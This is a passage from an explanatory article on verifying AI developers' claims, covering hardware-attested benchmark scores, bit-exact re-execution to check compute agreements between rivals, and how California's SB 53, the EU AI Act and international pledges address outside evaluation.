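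If the result includes a hash of the weights, it could also link the test to the deployed model. The researchers showed that the idea was feasible by building a prototype and running typical benchmarks on Llama 3.1. But Llama's weights are already public, so the prototype was not tested with a developer that had a secret model to protect.

An attested score can be genuine and still be a poor measure of danger. Allen and colleagues describe a similar limit for programs that fetch data from the web. A trusted computer can ensure that a weather report came from a particular site, but not that the report is accurate. Likewise, hardware can confirm that a model answered 500 questions about biological weapons, but someone has to judge whether those questions are a good test of how dangerous the model is.

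The method is best suited to fixed tests. Experts looking for unexpected behaviour usually need to read a model's answers and adapt their approach as they go, which reveals more about the model. Trusted hardware would also have helped little with METR's central question at Anthropic, which required interviews and judgement about a large collection of records.

### Re-running work to verify an agreement

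Companies or countries that agreed to limit AI development would have more reason to distrust one another than a customer has to distrust a host. Cankaya designed bit-exact re-execution with such agreements in mind. Cankaya assumes a "covert adversary", one that exploits gaps in monitoring but complies when it is likely to be caught. Two rival countries might both fit this description.

The chip owner declares what the chips computed, and the verifier then picks a sample to repeat. An exact match matters more here than in an ordinary dispute over quantization, because any tolerance for rounding errors leaves a cheating party room to hide messages or extra work. Statistical checks can limit that room but not remove it.

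The rounding errors are also useful evidence. In Cankaya's tests, they depended most on quantization and numerical precision, then on the software for one part of the model, and then on the type of GPU. A false declaration about any of these could therefore show up as a mismatch.

Cankaya tested the method on NVIDIA GPUs rented from commercial services, using models with public weights. The experiments did not cover a closed developer's data centre or verification between two governments. In either setting, the verifier would need the weights, and few countries would give a rival their best model. Cankaya notes that a zero-knowledge proof could replace the re-run, though it would require far more computation.

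Sampling declared work also cannot reveal undeclared machines. An agreement would need some way to count chips and to ensure that monitored servers had no unmonitored connections. Cankaya points to research on network taps for the latter.

Even a perfect re-run might not show what a computation was for. Suppose a company promised to spend a fifth of its computing on safety. A verifier could confirm that a training run took place as declared, but a run that teaches a model to find software vulnerabilities could serve defence, capability research or both. METR planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing between safety and other work, but Anthropic dropped the check before METR reached any conclusion, so the assessment doesn't show how hard the classification would have been.

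### What the law requires

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have stricter duties. They must publish and follow a safety framework, and they must publish a report when they release a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report must state the extent to which outside evaluators were involved, but the law does not require an audit.

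SB 53 also requires large developers to regularly send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models used inside the company. Developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets or security, but they must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted versions for five years. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

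The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission can request documents and demand access to a model, including its source code, to carry out its own evaluations. With that access, its experts could in principle compare the deployed model with the one described in the provider's safety documents. The Act is weaker on internal use, because one of its recitals excludes some models that a company uses purely for internal processes.

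A voluntary code of practice published in July 2025 gives more detail on how providers can comply. Its signatories agree to have independent outside evaluators test their most capable models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find qualified evaluators. They also send the EU's AI Office a report on each model and update it when circumstances change significantly.

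| Subject | SB 53 | EU AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of billed token counts | No specific rule | No specific rule |
| Notice of model changes | A public report for a new or substantially modified frontier model | Current documentation for the AI Office on request and for companies that build on the model |
| Proof that a named model answered a request | No requirement | No requirement, though the Commission can demand access to the model |

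These rules probably would not cover many of the changes that customers notice. Anthropic's cut to the default effort in Claude Code did not change the weights, and a temporary switch to an older model does not create a new model. Customers who object to such a change have to rely on their contract or on general consumer law, as the Claude Max subscribers are doing. A developer that released one model after describing the safety of another might violate SB 53's rule on misleading statements, but California would first need evidence that the two models differed.

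International commitments are looser. Anthropic and other companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, pledging to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. On 9 November 2026, six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised outside testing only "where appropriate" and set no deadlines. The United States, China, Google and Meta have not signed it.
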